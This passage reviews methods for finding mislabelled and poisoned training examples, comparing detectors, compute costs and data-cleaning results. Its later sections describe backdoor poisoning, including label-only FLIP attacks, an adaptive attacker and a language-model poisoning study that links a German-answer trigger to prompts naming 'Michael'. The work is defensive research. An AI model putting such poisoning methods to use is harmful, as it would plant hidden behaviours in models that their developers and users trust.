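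Random flagging has a recall equal to its false positive rate, so the competing methods can also be checked against chance. In the label-noise tests of Chen and colleagues, confident learning had a recall of 0.60 and a false positive rate of 0.62 on satellite images with 20% symmetric noise, slightly worse than random. Another competitor, based on a model that handles images and text, flagged almost exactly half of the good examples in every test, which is odd across such different datasets. Confident learning did far better than chance in Pickler and colleagues' benchmark and in Li and colleagues' tests, so I suspect a fault in the setup of these comparisons. MISF may still be a good detector, but its lead over these competitors is weak evidence of that.

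## Comparing detection quality with computing cost

A fair comparison of two detectors uses the same examples with the same corruption, has both flag the same number of examples, and accounts for everything else each one uses. Otherwise, a detector that finds 78% of the wrong labels may outperform one that finds 70% because it flagged more examples, trained four extra models or relied on trusted examples that the other didn't have.

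Pickler and colleagues give every method the same budget b, the share of the dataset that a person will recheck, so that each method flags the same number of examples. If a share η of the labels is wrong, a perfect ranking misses 1 − b/η of the errors for budgets up to η, and a random ranking misses 1 − b. With 20% of the labels wrong and a budget of 10%, the perfect ranking misses half the errors and the random one misses 90%. A useful detector's miss rate falls between these two.

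A method that trains new models also needs computing to find a good training recipe, which is easy to overlook. In each search, Li and colleagues tried eight learning rates, with two runs per rate of four epochs each on 90% of the data. Each search therefore took the equivalent of about 58 epochs on the full data, more than the 40 epochs of the final training run. A method that only analyzes a finished model doesn't need this search.

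Checking flagged labels by hand can take longer than the computing. On CIFAR-100N, confident learning flagged about 16,800 of the 50,000 labels and the label-swap audit flagged about 10,300. Confident learning's 6,500 extra flags caught about 4,300 more label errors, but checking them at ten seconds each would take a person about 18 hours. The computing for either method took less than half an hour.

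### What each method needs

In the table below, n is the number of examples and K is the number of classes. A prediction is one forward pass for one example, and a gradient is one forward and one backward pass. The influence, audit and early-loss rows assume the model is already trained.

| Method | Further trainings | Other computing | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip every label in turn | n(K − 1) | Predictions for the trusted examples after each training | Trusted examples |
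| Full matrix of flips and left-out examples | n² for two classes, about n²(K − 1) for more | One prediction per training | None |
| Guided flipping of m suspects, one new label each | m | n predictions to rank the suspects | Trusted examples |
| Influence estimates | 0 | One calculation with the inverse Hessian, then about n gradient-sized steps for all K labels | Trusted examples |
| DUTI, with g penalty settings and s steps for each | Up to g × s | An inverse-Hessian calculation at each step | Trusted examples; memory for nK label probabilities |
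| Label-swap audit | 0 | 3n gradients | Memory for K class averages |
| Threshold samples (the invented extra class) | 2, each about half length | Almost none, since training produces the logits | None |
| Confusion training | About 1.8, over six shrinking datasets | 36,000 extra update steps | Trigger-free images |
| Confident learning with k folds | k, each on (k − 1)/k of the data | n predictions | Training recipe |
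| Loss at an early checkpoint | 0 | n predictions | The checkpoint |

The number of trainings can be a misleading measure of computing, because trainings differ in length. Confident learning with four folds trains four models, but each uses three quarters of the data, so together they take as much computing as three trainings on all of it. Li and colleagues also trained these models for 10 epochs instead of 40. The four trainings therefore took about three quarters as much computing as training the one model that the audit examined.

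The audit computes three gradients per example because it needs the class averages before it can compare anything with them. Storing the first set of gradients would avoid recomputing them, but would take about 590 gigabytes for 50,000 images and 2.95 million parameters. The class averages take much less memory, but the amount grows with the number of classes. With 1,000 classes, the audit used 21.1 GiB of GPU memory. Keeping a random tenth of the parameters cut this to 11.2 GiB and changed the AUC by no more than 0.001.

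### Why retraining doesn't scale

This comparison assumes 50,000 examples in ten classes and six minutes per training, roughly the time Li and colleagues needed for each short training in confident learning.

- Trying all 450,000 single-label changes takes 45,000 hours, or about 5 years on one GPU.
- Filling the n² matrix, with only one alternative label per example, takes 2.5 billion trainings, or about 28,500 GPU-years. Trying all nine alternatives takes about 257,000.
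- Trying one guided label for the most suspect 1% takes 500 trainings, or 50 hours.

Six minutes is optimistic. A full 40-epoch run took 27 to 33 minutes, which would raise the first figure to about 26 GPU-years.

Guided flipping takes 1/900 as much computing as trying every change, but it can miss most of the errors. If 10% of the labels are wrong, there are 5,000 errors, and a shortlist of 500 can contain at most a tenth of them. A shortlist based on the loss of a fitted model will also leave out wrong labels that the model has learned to predict confidently. And if the one label it tries isn't the true one, the test may miss a mislabelled example. Trying all nine alternatives for each of the 500 suspects would take 450 hours.

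Even with unlimited computing, the effect of one label may be too small to measure. Li and colleagues trained ViT-S five times on the mildest CIFAR-10N labels, changing only the random seed, and accuracy ranged from 94.5% to 94.8%. Removing about 2,600 flagged examples, most of them mislabelled, raised average accuracy by 1.6 points, or about 0.0006 points per example. That is a sixteenth of one image in a test set of 10,000, and the standard deviation between seeds was nearly 200 times as large. Measuring an effect that small by accuracy would take more than 200,000 training runs for each flip. Measuring loss instead would be more sensitive, and using the same seed before and after the flip should help. Even so, one retraining per flip looks like a poor test for a large network.

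A person could check the same 500 labels in under an hour and a half, at ten seconds each. Using 50 GPU-hours on them makes sense only if human checks are expensive or unreliable, as they may be for tissue samples.

### The label-swap audit against confident learning

Li and colleagues published a direct comparison in November 2026. They used ViT-S and 11 sets of noisy image labels, trained each model five times, and scored both methods on the same 5,000 examples from each set. Each method determined how many examples it flagged. The recall figures below are calculated from the published precision and flag counts.

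| Average over 11 settings | Label-swap audit | Confident learning | Statistical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further trainings | 0 | 4 | – |
| Time | 14 seconds | About 23 minutes | – |
| AUC | 0.958 | 0.969 | p = 0.21 |
| Precision | 0.94 | 0.85 | p = 0.00098 |
| Recall | 0.70 | 0.78 | None reported |
| Flagged share as a percentage of the true noise rate | 74% | 93% | None reported |

The difference in precision has the strongest statistical support, since the audit was more precise in all 11 settings. However, the p-value is probably too small because its calculation assumes the settings are independent, but most of them reuse the same CIFAR images.

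Confident learning estimated the noise rate more accurately than the audit in nine of the 11 settings. Its average error was 2.7 percentage points, compared with 5.6 for the audit. A sign test gives a p-value of about 0.07, so this advantage is likely but not firmly established.

The overall difference in average AUC between the audit and confident learning isn't significant, but which method averaged higher depended on the kind of label error. Confident learning had the higher AUC on all five sets of annotators' labels, averaging 0.971 against the audit's 0.941. On the five sets with random errors, the audit averaged 0.992 and confident learning 0.984.

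Part of the precision gap comes from how many examples each method flagged. On all five annotator sets, confident learning flagged more examples than the audit and found more of the errors, but it also raised more false flags. The number of flags can't explain the whole gap, because in five other settings the audit had both higher precision and higher recall.

The running times differ mostly because the methods covered different numbers of examples. The audit took 14 seconds for 5,000 examples, while confident learning took 23 minutes to compute predictions for all 50,000. Auditing all 50,000 took 146 seconds, which reduces the audit's speed advantage from about 100 times to about 9. The audit also needs a trained model, and training it took about half an hour, so someone who has only the data would get an answer sooner from confident learning.

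The audited model had also fitted the wrong labels in its training data, whereas confident learning scored each label with a model that had not been trained on it. The table below gives AUCs for the finished model and for a checkpoint from the second epoch of the same run.

| Labels | Confident learning | Audit of the finished model | Audit after 2 epochs | Loss after 2 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
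| CIFAR-10N, mildest | 0.989 | 0.958 | 0.991 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10N, one annotator | 0.991 | 0.972 | 0.996 | 0.993 |
| CIFAR-10N, noisiest | 0.967 | 0.965 | 0.992 | 0.980 |
| CIFAR-10, 20% random | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-10, 60% random | 0.984 | 0.995 | 0.998 | 0.992 |
| CIFAR-100N | 0.925 | 0.912 | 0.944 | 0.932 |

With the early checkpoint, the audit beat confident learning in all six settings, so its weakness on annotators' errors seems to come mainly from the state of the model. The plain loss also beat confident learning in all six. Two epochs of training take only about a minute and a half, so this detector takes little compute, at least for pretrained image models. It's less reliable when the classes are very similar, as in the species dataset, where even the audit did poorly after two epochs.

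### When annotators confuse two classes

The ranking reversed under asymmetric noise, where Li and colleagues moved 40% of the labels in each affected class to a similar class. The audit was clearly better:

| | CIFAR-10: audit | CIFAR-10: confident learning | CIFAR-100: audit | CIFAR-100: confident learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.992 | 0.919 | 0.935 | 0.691 |
| Precision | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.56 |
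| Recall | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Share flagged | 17.9% | 17.4% | 26.7% | 47.4% |
| Share truly wrong | 20.1% | 20.1% | 39.9% | 39.9% |

On CIFAR-100, the two methods found about the same share of the errors. But in a dataset of 50,000 images, confident learning would wrongly flag about 10,400 correct labels, and the audit about 640.

Training on other examples gives little protection when those examples contain the same mistake, because the model then learns to expect it.

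The audit had the higher AUC and precision in all ten runs. Those runs used only two corrupted datasets and one network, and the five runs on each dataset differed only in random seed. They are good evidence about these two datasets but weaker evidence about asymmetric noise in general.

### Running times for the other methods

*Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* reports that confusion training took 150 minutes on CIFAR-10 and 93 minutes on GTSRB, using one RTX 2080 Ti GPU. Spectral Signature, a detector that trains one model and looks for outliers in its internal features, took 77 and 41 minutes. Confusion training therefore took about twice as long. The ratio is higher on GTSRB, probably because confusion training adds the same 36,000 steps on both datasets, while an ordinary training run is shorter on GTSRB.

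These minutes aren't comparable with those of the label-swap audit, so it is safer to compare the number of full training runs. Li and colleagues used a newer GPU, the RTX 4090, and started from pretrained networks, which made each of their runs much shorter.

A small network can check the training data for a larger one. In the confusion-training experiments, a ResNet18 with 11 million parameters cleaned ImageNet for a vision transformer with 150 million. The transformer reached about 81% accuracy, and neither of the two backdoor triggers nor any blended pattern worked on it. When the final model takes a lot of computation to train, training a small one twice adds relatively little.

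Audits that use a finished model also become slower as the model grows. Auditing 5,000 news articles took 30 seconds with the language model RoBERTa but 16 minutes with Qwen3-1.7B, which is more than ten times larger. At that rate, auditing all 50,000 articles would take about 160 minutes, longer than the 129 minutes it took to train the larger model.

The running time of influence estimates depends mainly on the inverse-Hessian calculation. If this calculation took 1,000 steps with 128 images each, it would process 128,000 images, or about two and a half passes through a dataset of 50,000. That would take far less computation than retraining, but a large network might need many more steps or fail to give a stable answer. DUTI needs such a calculation at each of its own steps, so it takes many times more computation.

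No benchmark compares all these methods on the same data and hardware. Pickler and colleagues restrict their benchmark to methods that work with ordinary training. They include the margin score that threshold samples rely on, but not the planted class that sets its cut-off. They also exclude DynaCor, which corrupts some labels on purpose and trains a detector on the results. Li and colleagues don't test DUTI, threshold samples or influence estimates with the full inverse Hessian. Confusion training has separate tests on backdoors, so its recall there doesn't measure how well it would find annotators' mistakes.

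### Choosing a method by the resources available

Flipping every label is practical for a few dozen or a few hundred examples if the classifier trains in a fraction of a second. At a hundredth of a second per training, computing the full two-class matrix takes under half a minute for 49 patients and nearly three hours for 1,000. Computing time grows quadratically with the number of examples, so the method soon becomes impractical for larger datasets.

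Anyone training a model on a large image dataset should save an early checkpoint and the logits from each epoch. They can then rank examples with almost no extra computation, using either the early loss or the score that Pickler and colleagues recommend, a margin computed from probabilities averaged over the epochs. Threshold samples require two half-length trainings, which are worthwhile if the checker needs a cut-off and has no verified labels to set one. Confident learning is a reasonable choice when only the data and a training recipe are available, unless annotators often confuse particular pairs of classes.

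If only a finished image model and its training set are available, the label-swap audit is the best-supported option. The audit has low recall on text, so a new training run is worth considering there, either for confident learning or to get an early checkpoint. With only two classes, the audit can skip the second gradient.

A checker who has trusted examples can use influence estimates to find which label changes would most improve predictions on those examples. DUTI is better reserved for small datasets where many labels may be wrong in the same way. Confusion training doesn't replace a label-noise detector, but it is worth the two training runs it needs if the data comes from a source that might be hostile and the checker can collect a couple of thousand images without triggers.

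## Cleaning the data and checking the retrained model

Once a detector has listed suspect examples, the checker can remove them, relabel them or send them to a person. The checker has to retrain the model on the cleaned data and test it to find out which option is best and whether any of them helps, because the detector's precision and AUC don't measure either.

### Removing, relabelling and reviewing

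When good examples are plentiful, removal is usually the safest automatic choice. A correct flag takes an error out of training even if nobody knows the true label, and a false flag costs one good example. Relabelling keeps the example but can also introduce errors. Suppose a share P of the flagged labels is wrong, and the proposed label is the true one for a share r of those. After relabelling everything on the list, the share of wrong labels is

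1 − Pr

because a label ends up right only where the old one was wrong and the proposal is correct. Relabelling therefore reduces the number of errors only if P(1 + r) > 1. With two classes r is 1, so more than half of the flags must be correct. The 2006 heuristic of reversing every flagged tumour label depends on this condition.

Removal has a clearer advantage over relabelling when there are more classes. Suppose a detector flags 1,000 images, of which 950 are mislabelled, and proposes the true class for 75% of those 950. Relabelling all 1,000 leaves about 288 wrong labels, while removing them eliminates all 950 wrong labels but loses 50 good images.

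Removing or relabelling flagged examples is risky for a small class, because detectors tend to raise too many false flags there. Removal could leave very few examples, and relabelling could turn rare but correct labels into wrong ones. A reviewer's time is probably best spent on these flags.

Reviewers can usually see that a cat labelled "dog" is a mistake, but they are poor at recognising clean-label poison, in which the pixels are altered and the label is unchanged. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 48 professional annotators inspected images from 16 attacks. They missed over 86% of the clean-label poisoned images, which is close to chance. A quick look is therefore not enough to establish that an example can be trusted. In the same experiment, one detector that relies on 100 clean images did worse than random when one of them was poisoned.

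If inspection confirms that some examples are poisoned, they are worth keeping to help find others. SAGE starts from a small set of examples that experts have verified as clean or poisoned, and flags training images that resemble the poisoned examples more than the clean ones. On CIFAR-10, it found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images in every test of attacks aimed at a single target image. The attacks then succeeded at most 5% of the time, and the method discarded less than 2% of the training data. Against backdoors, one competing method reduced attack success more than SAGE did, but it discarded so much data that the model's accuracy fell below 50%. A report on cleaning should therefore give the amount of data discarded as well as the attack's success rate.

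### Retraining with a random control

Removing flagged examples changes both the size and the quality of the training set, and either change can affect accuracy. To separate the two effects, the checker removes the same number of randomly chosen examples instead and retrains with the same recipe and random seed. If accuracy changes just as much, the change can't be attributed to removing the flagged examples in particular.

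Li and colleagues compared removing the examples flagged by the label-swap audit with removing examples at random. Removing the flagged examples raised test accuracy in all 22 noisy image settings, by 11.5 points on average, while random removal changed it by between −1.7 and +1.8 points. The audit did little harm on datasets with no added noise, where it removed at most 1.2% of the examples and accuracy changed by no more than 0.13 points.

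The table gives test accuracy for ViT-S. The last column comes from training on the original labels, which are mostly correct.

| Labels | Before cleaning | Audit's flags removed | As many random examples removed | Confident learning's flags removed | Original labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, mildest | 94.6% | 96.3% | 94.7% | 97.0% | 98.4% |
| CIFAR-10N, noisiest | 72.1% | 89.1% | 73.0% | 90.5% | 98.4% |
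| CIFAR-10, 60% random | 48.1% | 94.7% | 49.9% | 94.0% | 98.4% |
| CIFAR-100N | 68.9% | 75.7% | 68.9% | 78.9% | 90.8% |
| Food-101N | 80.3% | 82.2% | 79.9% | 82.3% | – |

Cleaning worked best on random errors. With 60% random noise on CIFAR-10, removing the examples the audit flagged recovered about 93% of the accuracy lost to wrong labels. It recovered 65% for the noisiest CIFAR-10N labels and only 31% for CIFAR-100N, where the audit misses more than half of the errors.

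The choice of detector also affected accuracy. Over the 11 ViT-S settings, average accuracy was 77.3% before cleaning and 90.2% after removing the examples the audit flagged. Removing the same number of highest-loss examples gave 85.8%, and removing the examples confident learning flagged gave 90.3%.

The audit and confident learning nearly tied overall, but confident learning gave higher accuracy on all six sets of labels from annotators or the web, even though its flags were less precise. On CIFAR-100N it removed about 2,200 more correctly labelled images than the audit did, but left only about 18% of the remaining labels wrong, compared with 26% after the audit. With 50,000 images to start from, the remaining errors seem to have hurt accuracy more than the loss of some good examples did. A smaller dataset might give the opposite result.

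### A case where cleaning brought no gain

Dobles Montalvan, Mohsen and de Weerd (2026), in *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction*, tried to clean a dataset of 870,514 apps. An app is labeled "removed" if it disappeared from the store between two observations, and "stable" if it was still there at the second. Models trained on these labels are supposed to predict which apps break Google's rules, but developers also withdraw apps voluntarily, and some spam apps stay up because nobody has caught them yet. Dobles Montalvan and colleagues treat both as label noise.

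They used three detectors, none of which changes labels to find errors:

- Isolation Forest flags apps that look unusual among those with the same label.
- A neighbour check flags an app if most of its five nearest neighbours have the other label.
- A prediction check flags an app if logistic regression, trained on other apps, predicts the other label.

All three agreed on only 7,598 apps, less than 1% of the data, while 392,954 apps got at least one flag. The researchers dropped different sets of flagged apps from the 609,359 used for training, then retrained a model made of decision trees. They tested how well it told removed apps from stable ones on 261,155 other apps. Its AUC was 0.791 before cleaning.

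| Apps taken out of training | Number | Change in AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by all three detectors | 5,288 | −0.0009 |
| Flagged by Isolation Forest | 30,430 | −0.0026 |
| Flagged by the neighbour check | 162,690 | −0.0056 |
| Flagged by the prediction check | 185,451 | −0.0227 |
| Flagged by any detector | 275,254 | −0.0218 |

Flipping labels didn't help either. In a version trained on 100,000 apps, flipping the labels that all three detectors flagged moved AUC from 0.7941 to 0.7935. With looser detector settings, the changes were +0.0001 and −0.0055. An earlier run had shown a small gain from flipping, but it disappeared once the researchers used the same validation set for every experiment.

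One likely reason is that the agreed set was too small, since correcting fewer than one label in a hundred can't move an average over 261,155 apps very far. The problem with the larger sets was that they contained many difficult but informative apps. The prediction check removed almost every app that logistic regression got wrong, so the new model probably learned to imitate logistic regression. The smaller training set is unlikely to explain the loss, since a model trained on 100,000 apps had done just as well as one trained on all of them. But the study doesn't report removing apps at random as a control, which would have tested this directly.

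The test labels were also noisy. If 5% of them don't match the policy outcome, a model that predicts every outcome correctly will score 95%, and a model that has learned some of the same errors may score higher. Li and colleagues avoided most of this problem on CIFAR by testing on images with mostly correct labels. A few hundred verified test examples would have made the Google Play result much easier to interpret.

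It isn't certain that most of the disputed labels were wrong. Dobles Montalvan and colleagues trained a model only on apps that all three detectors had flagged, and it had an AUC of 0.25 on the test set, far below chance. They take this as strong evidence of inconsistent labels, but two of the detectors flag apps whose labels go against the usual pattern, so a model trained on those apps would learn the reverse pattern even if every label were correct.

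The comparison with two malware scanners is better evidence because it uses outside information. Under the strictest criterion, the agreed flags were only 0.43 times as common among removed apps that both scanners classified as malicious as among all removed apps. This is consistent with many of the flagged removals being voluntary, though an app can also break the store's rules without being malware.

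### Backdoors made by changing labels only

For poisoned data, test accuracy isn't enough to check the retrained model, because a backdoored model can behave normally when the trigger is absent. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) studied an attack called FLIP, which plants a backdoor by changing only the labels. The trigger appears only when someone uses the finished model, so the training images contain no trigger for confusion training to detect. Changing 3% of the labels in CIFAR-10 made a network classify 99.7% of trucks with the trigger as deer, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by only about three percentage points.

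Each changed label is still wrong for its image, which gives ordinary label checks a chance. One simple check takes an image's 20 nearest neighbours and counts how many have a different label. Dey and Islam applied it to a backdoor that turns dogs into cats, and changed only the features used to decide which images are neighbours:

| Features used to find neighbours | AUC |
|---|---|
| From the network trained on the poisoned labels | 0.546 |
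| From DINOv2, a public image model trained without labels | 0.967 |
| From the same kind of network trained on correct labels | 0.995 |

The last row is a control, since nobody with correct labels would need the check. It rules out the type of network as the reason the features became nearly useless, and the cause was that the network had learned to fit the attacker's labels.

Dey and Islam then deleted the suspect images and retrained the model. They compared SPECTRE with an audit that uses DINOv2 features. SPECTRE looks for outliers in the poisoned network's features, while the audit tests whether an image resembles the average of another class more than the average of its own. Attack success is the share of triggered images that the retrained model puts in the attacker's class.

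| Backdoor | Defence | Images deleted | Accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | None | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Truck to deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Truck to deer | Class-average audit | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dog to cat | None | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dog to cat | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dog to cat | Class-average audit | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

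The two methods differ even more in how much good data they delete. To catch 90% of the changed labels in the truck backdoor, SPECTRE had to delete 8,555 correctly labelled images, whereas the class-average audit deleted 69. For dogs and cats, the audit would have to delete 2,082 correctly labelled images, and SPECTRE couldn't reach 90% even by deleting half of every class. These figures use cut-offs chosen with the changed labels already known. At the cut-off a defender could set without knowing them, the audit caught 91% of the changed labels in the truck backdoor and 68% in the dog backdoor.

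The audit also left about a quarter of the attack in place for two other pairs of similar classes, cat to dog and car to truck. Even a network trained on correct labels classifies 6% of triggered dogs as cats, so not all of the remaining 24.3% is due to the backdoor.

The method with the better detection score sometimes produced a more harmful model. On the dog backdoor, confident learning had an AUC of 0.959 and the class-average audit had 0.951, both using DINOv2 features. After each method deleted 2,728 images, attack success was 67.3% with confident learning and 25.7% with the audit. This happened because AUC measures the whole ranking, while deletion affects only the top of it, where the audit had placed many more of the changed labels.

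A refined version of the neighbour check also had a slightly higher AUC than the original on two backdoors, but it left attack success about three points higher on each. This is weaker evidence because repeated runs of the class-average audit also varied by about three points.

The defence was much weaker against an attacker who knew about it. At a fixed false alarm rate, the class-average audit found only 1.4% of the changed labels in the dog backdoor, while the neighbour check, which had done worse against the ordinary attack, found 58.5%.

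Dey and Islam also found that, past a certain point, catching more of the changed labels made no measurable difference to attack success. When each method deleted 5% of the data against an informed attacker, the neighbour check caught 45% of the changed labels and the class-average audit caught 28%. After retraining, attack success was 22% with the neighbour check and 24% with the audit, a gap that could easily be chance. Without any cleaning, attack success would have been only four or five points higher.

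Deletion may not always have such a ceiling, since more than half of the changed labels remained in both cases. It did remove the truck backdoor, where the audit could find nearly all of the changed labels. The number of poisoned examples left may matter more than the share removed. The UK's AI Security Institute describes tests in which as few as 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of every size tried, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. If the same number were enough elsewhere, deleting 90% of 5,000 poisoned documents would leave 500, twice as many as the attacker needed.

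The neighbour and class-average audits compare labels without perturbing them, so these results don't directly measure how well label perturbation would work. They do suggest a risk for any method that changes a label and measures how a model trained on poisoned data responds. Such a method may depend on the same distorted features that reduced the neighbour check's AUC to 0.546. The relabelling estimate and the label-swap audit cancel the model's confidence, but that would not repair the features. The label-swap audit may be less affected because it also uses earlier layers, which fitting seems to change less, but this needs testing on label-only backdoors.

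A promising alternative is to flip labels for a small classifier built on frozen features from a model that never saw the suspect labels. Such a classifier is quick to retrain, and the attacker's labels can't alter its features. The features must still suit the data. A nearest-neighbour classifier using DINOv2 features is right 96.3% of the time on CIFAR-10, but it may do much worse on medical scans or satellite photographs. Dey and Islam used only CIFAR-10, one type of network and one working trigger, and they tested deletion but not relabelling.

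Dey and Islam could measure attack success on the retrained model because they knew the trigger, which a real defender usually doesn't. The defender can plant a known backdoor in a copy of the data and see whether the cleaning procedure removes it, but passing that test doesn't guarantee that the procedure will work against a different attack.

### Poison that acts only after clean data are added

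Training a model on a new batch of data and checking its behaviour can fail to show that the batch is unsafe to add to the main dataset. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that poison with little effect on its own can create a backdoor once it is mixed with clean examples.

In one experiment, the researchers first trained a small network on correctly labelled digits. They then trained it further on 500 poisoned images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and the label "7", together with 2,000 correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. To test whether the network had learned a general backdoor, they put the patch on new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, digits that had never been poisoned.

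| Added to the training set | Patched 5, 6, 8 and 9 classified as 7 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.8% |
| 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch | 60.5% |
| 9,000 more correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 | 6.2% |

Every run had the same number of training steps, so longer training doesn't explain the increase. With only the poisoned batch, the network could associate the label "7" with either the patch or the shapes of 0 to 4, because the two always appear together. Clean images of 0 to 4 rule out the shapes, which leaves the patch. More images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 don't resolve the ambiguity.

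The poison made the network classify patched images of 0 to 4 as 7 almost every time, with or without the clean images. Adding the clean images made the backdoor spread to other digits.

The effect was larger in a language model, Qwen3-8B. Clarke and colleagues instructed a copy of the model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, all for a user called Michael. A model trained on those lists alone never answered ordinary questions in German. When they added 100,000 similar lists to the training data, written for other users without the German instruction, the trained model answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps still had no effect.

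Clarke and colleagues offer a simple regression model as a possible explanation. It predicts the strength of the backdoor, from 0 to 1, as

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + s·n_c))

Here n_p is the number of poisoned examples, n_c is the number of clean ones, and s runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data that match the poison except for the trigger. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give a strength of 0.03. Adding 5,000 closely matched clean examples raises it to 0.63, and adding 100,000 raises it to 0.76. Unrelated clean data leave it at 0.03. The formula reproduces the general shape of the results but doesn't explain why enough poison sometimes works without any clean data.

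Training on a batch in isolation can therefore underestimate the batch's later effect. Flip tests and influence estimates computed within the batch have the same problem, because the effect of changing a label depends on the other training examples. A check that compares each image with its label is less affected, since a patched 3 labelled "7" is wrong whatever the other data are. Such a check would not help with the number lists, because none of them contains a German word or an incorrect answer.

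It is safer to combine the data first, then audit the full mixture and test the model trained on it. If another batch is added later, the earlier result no longer covers the whole dataset, even if every new example is clean.
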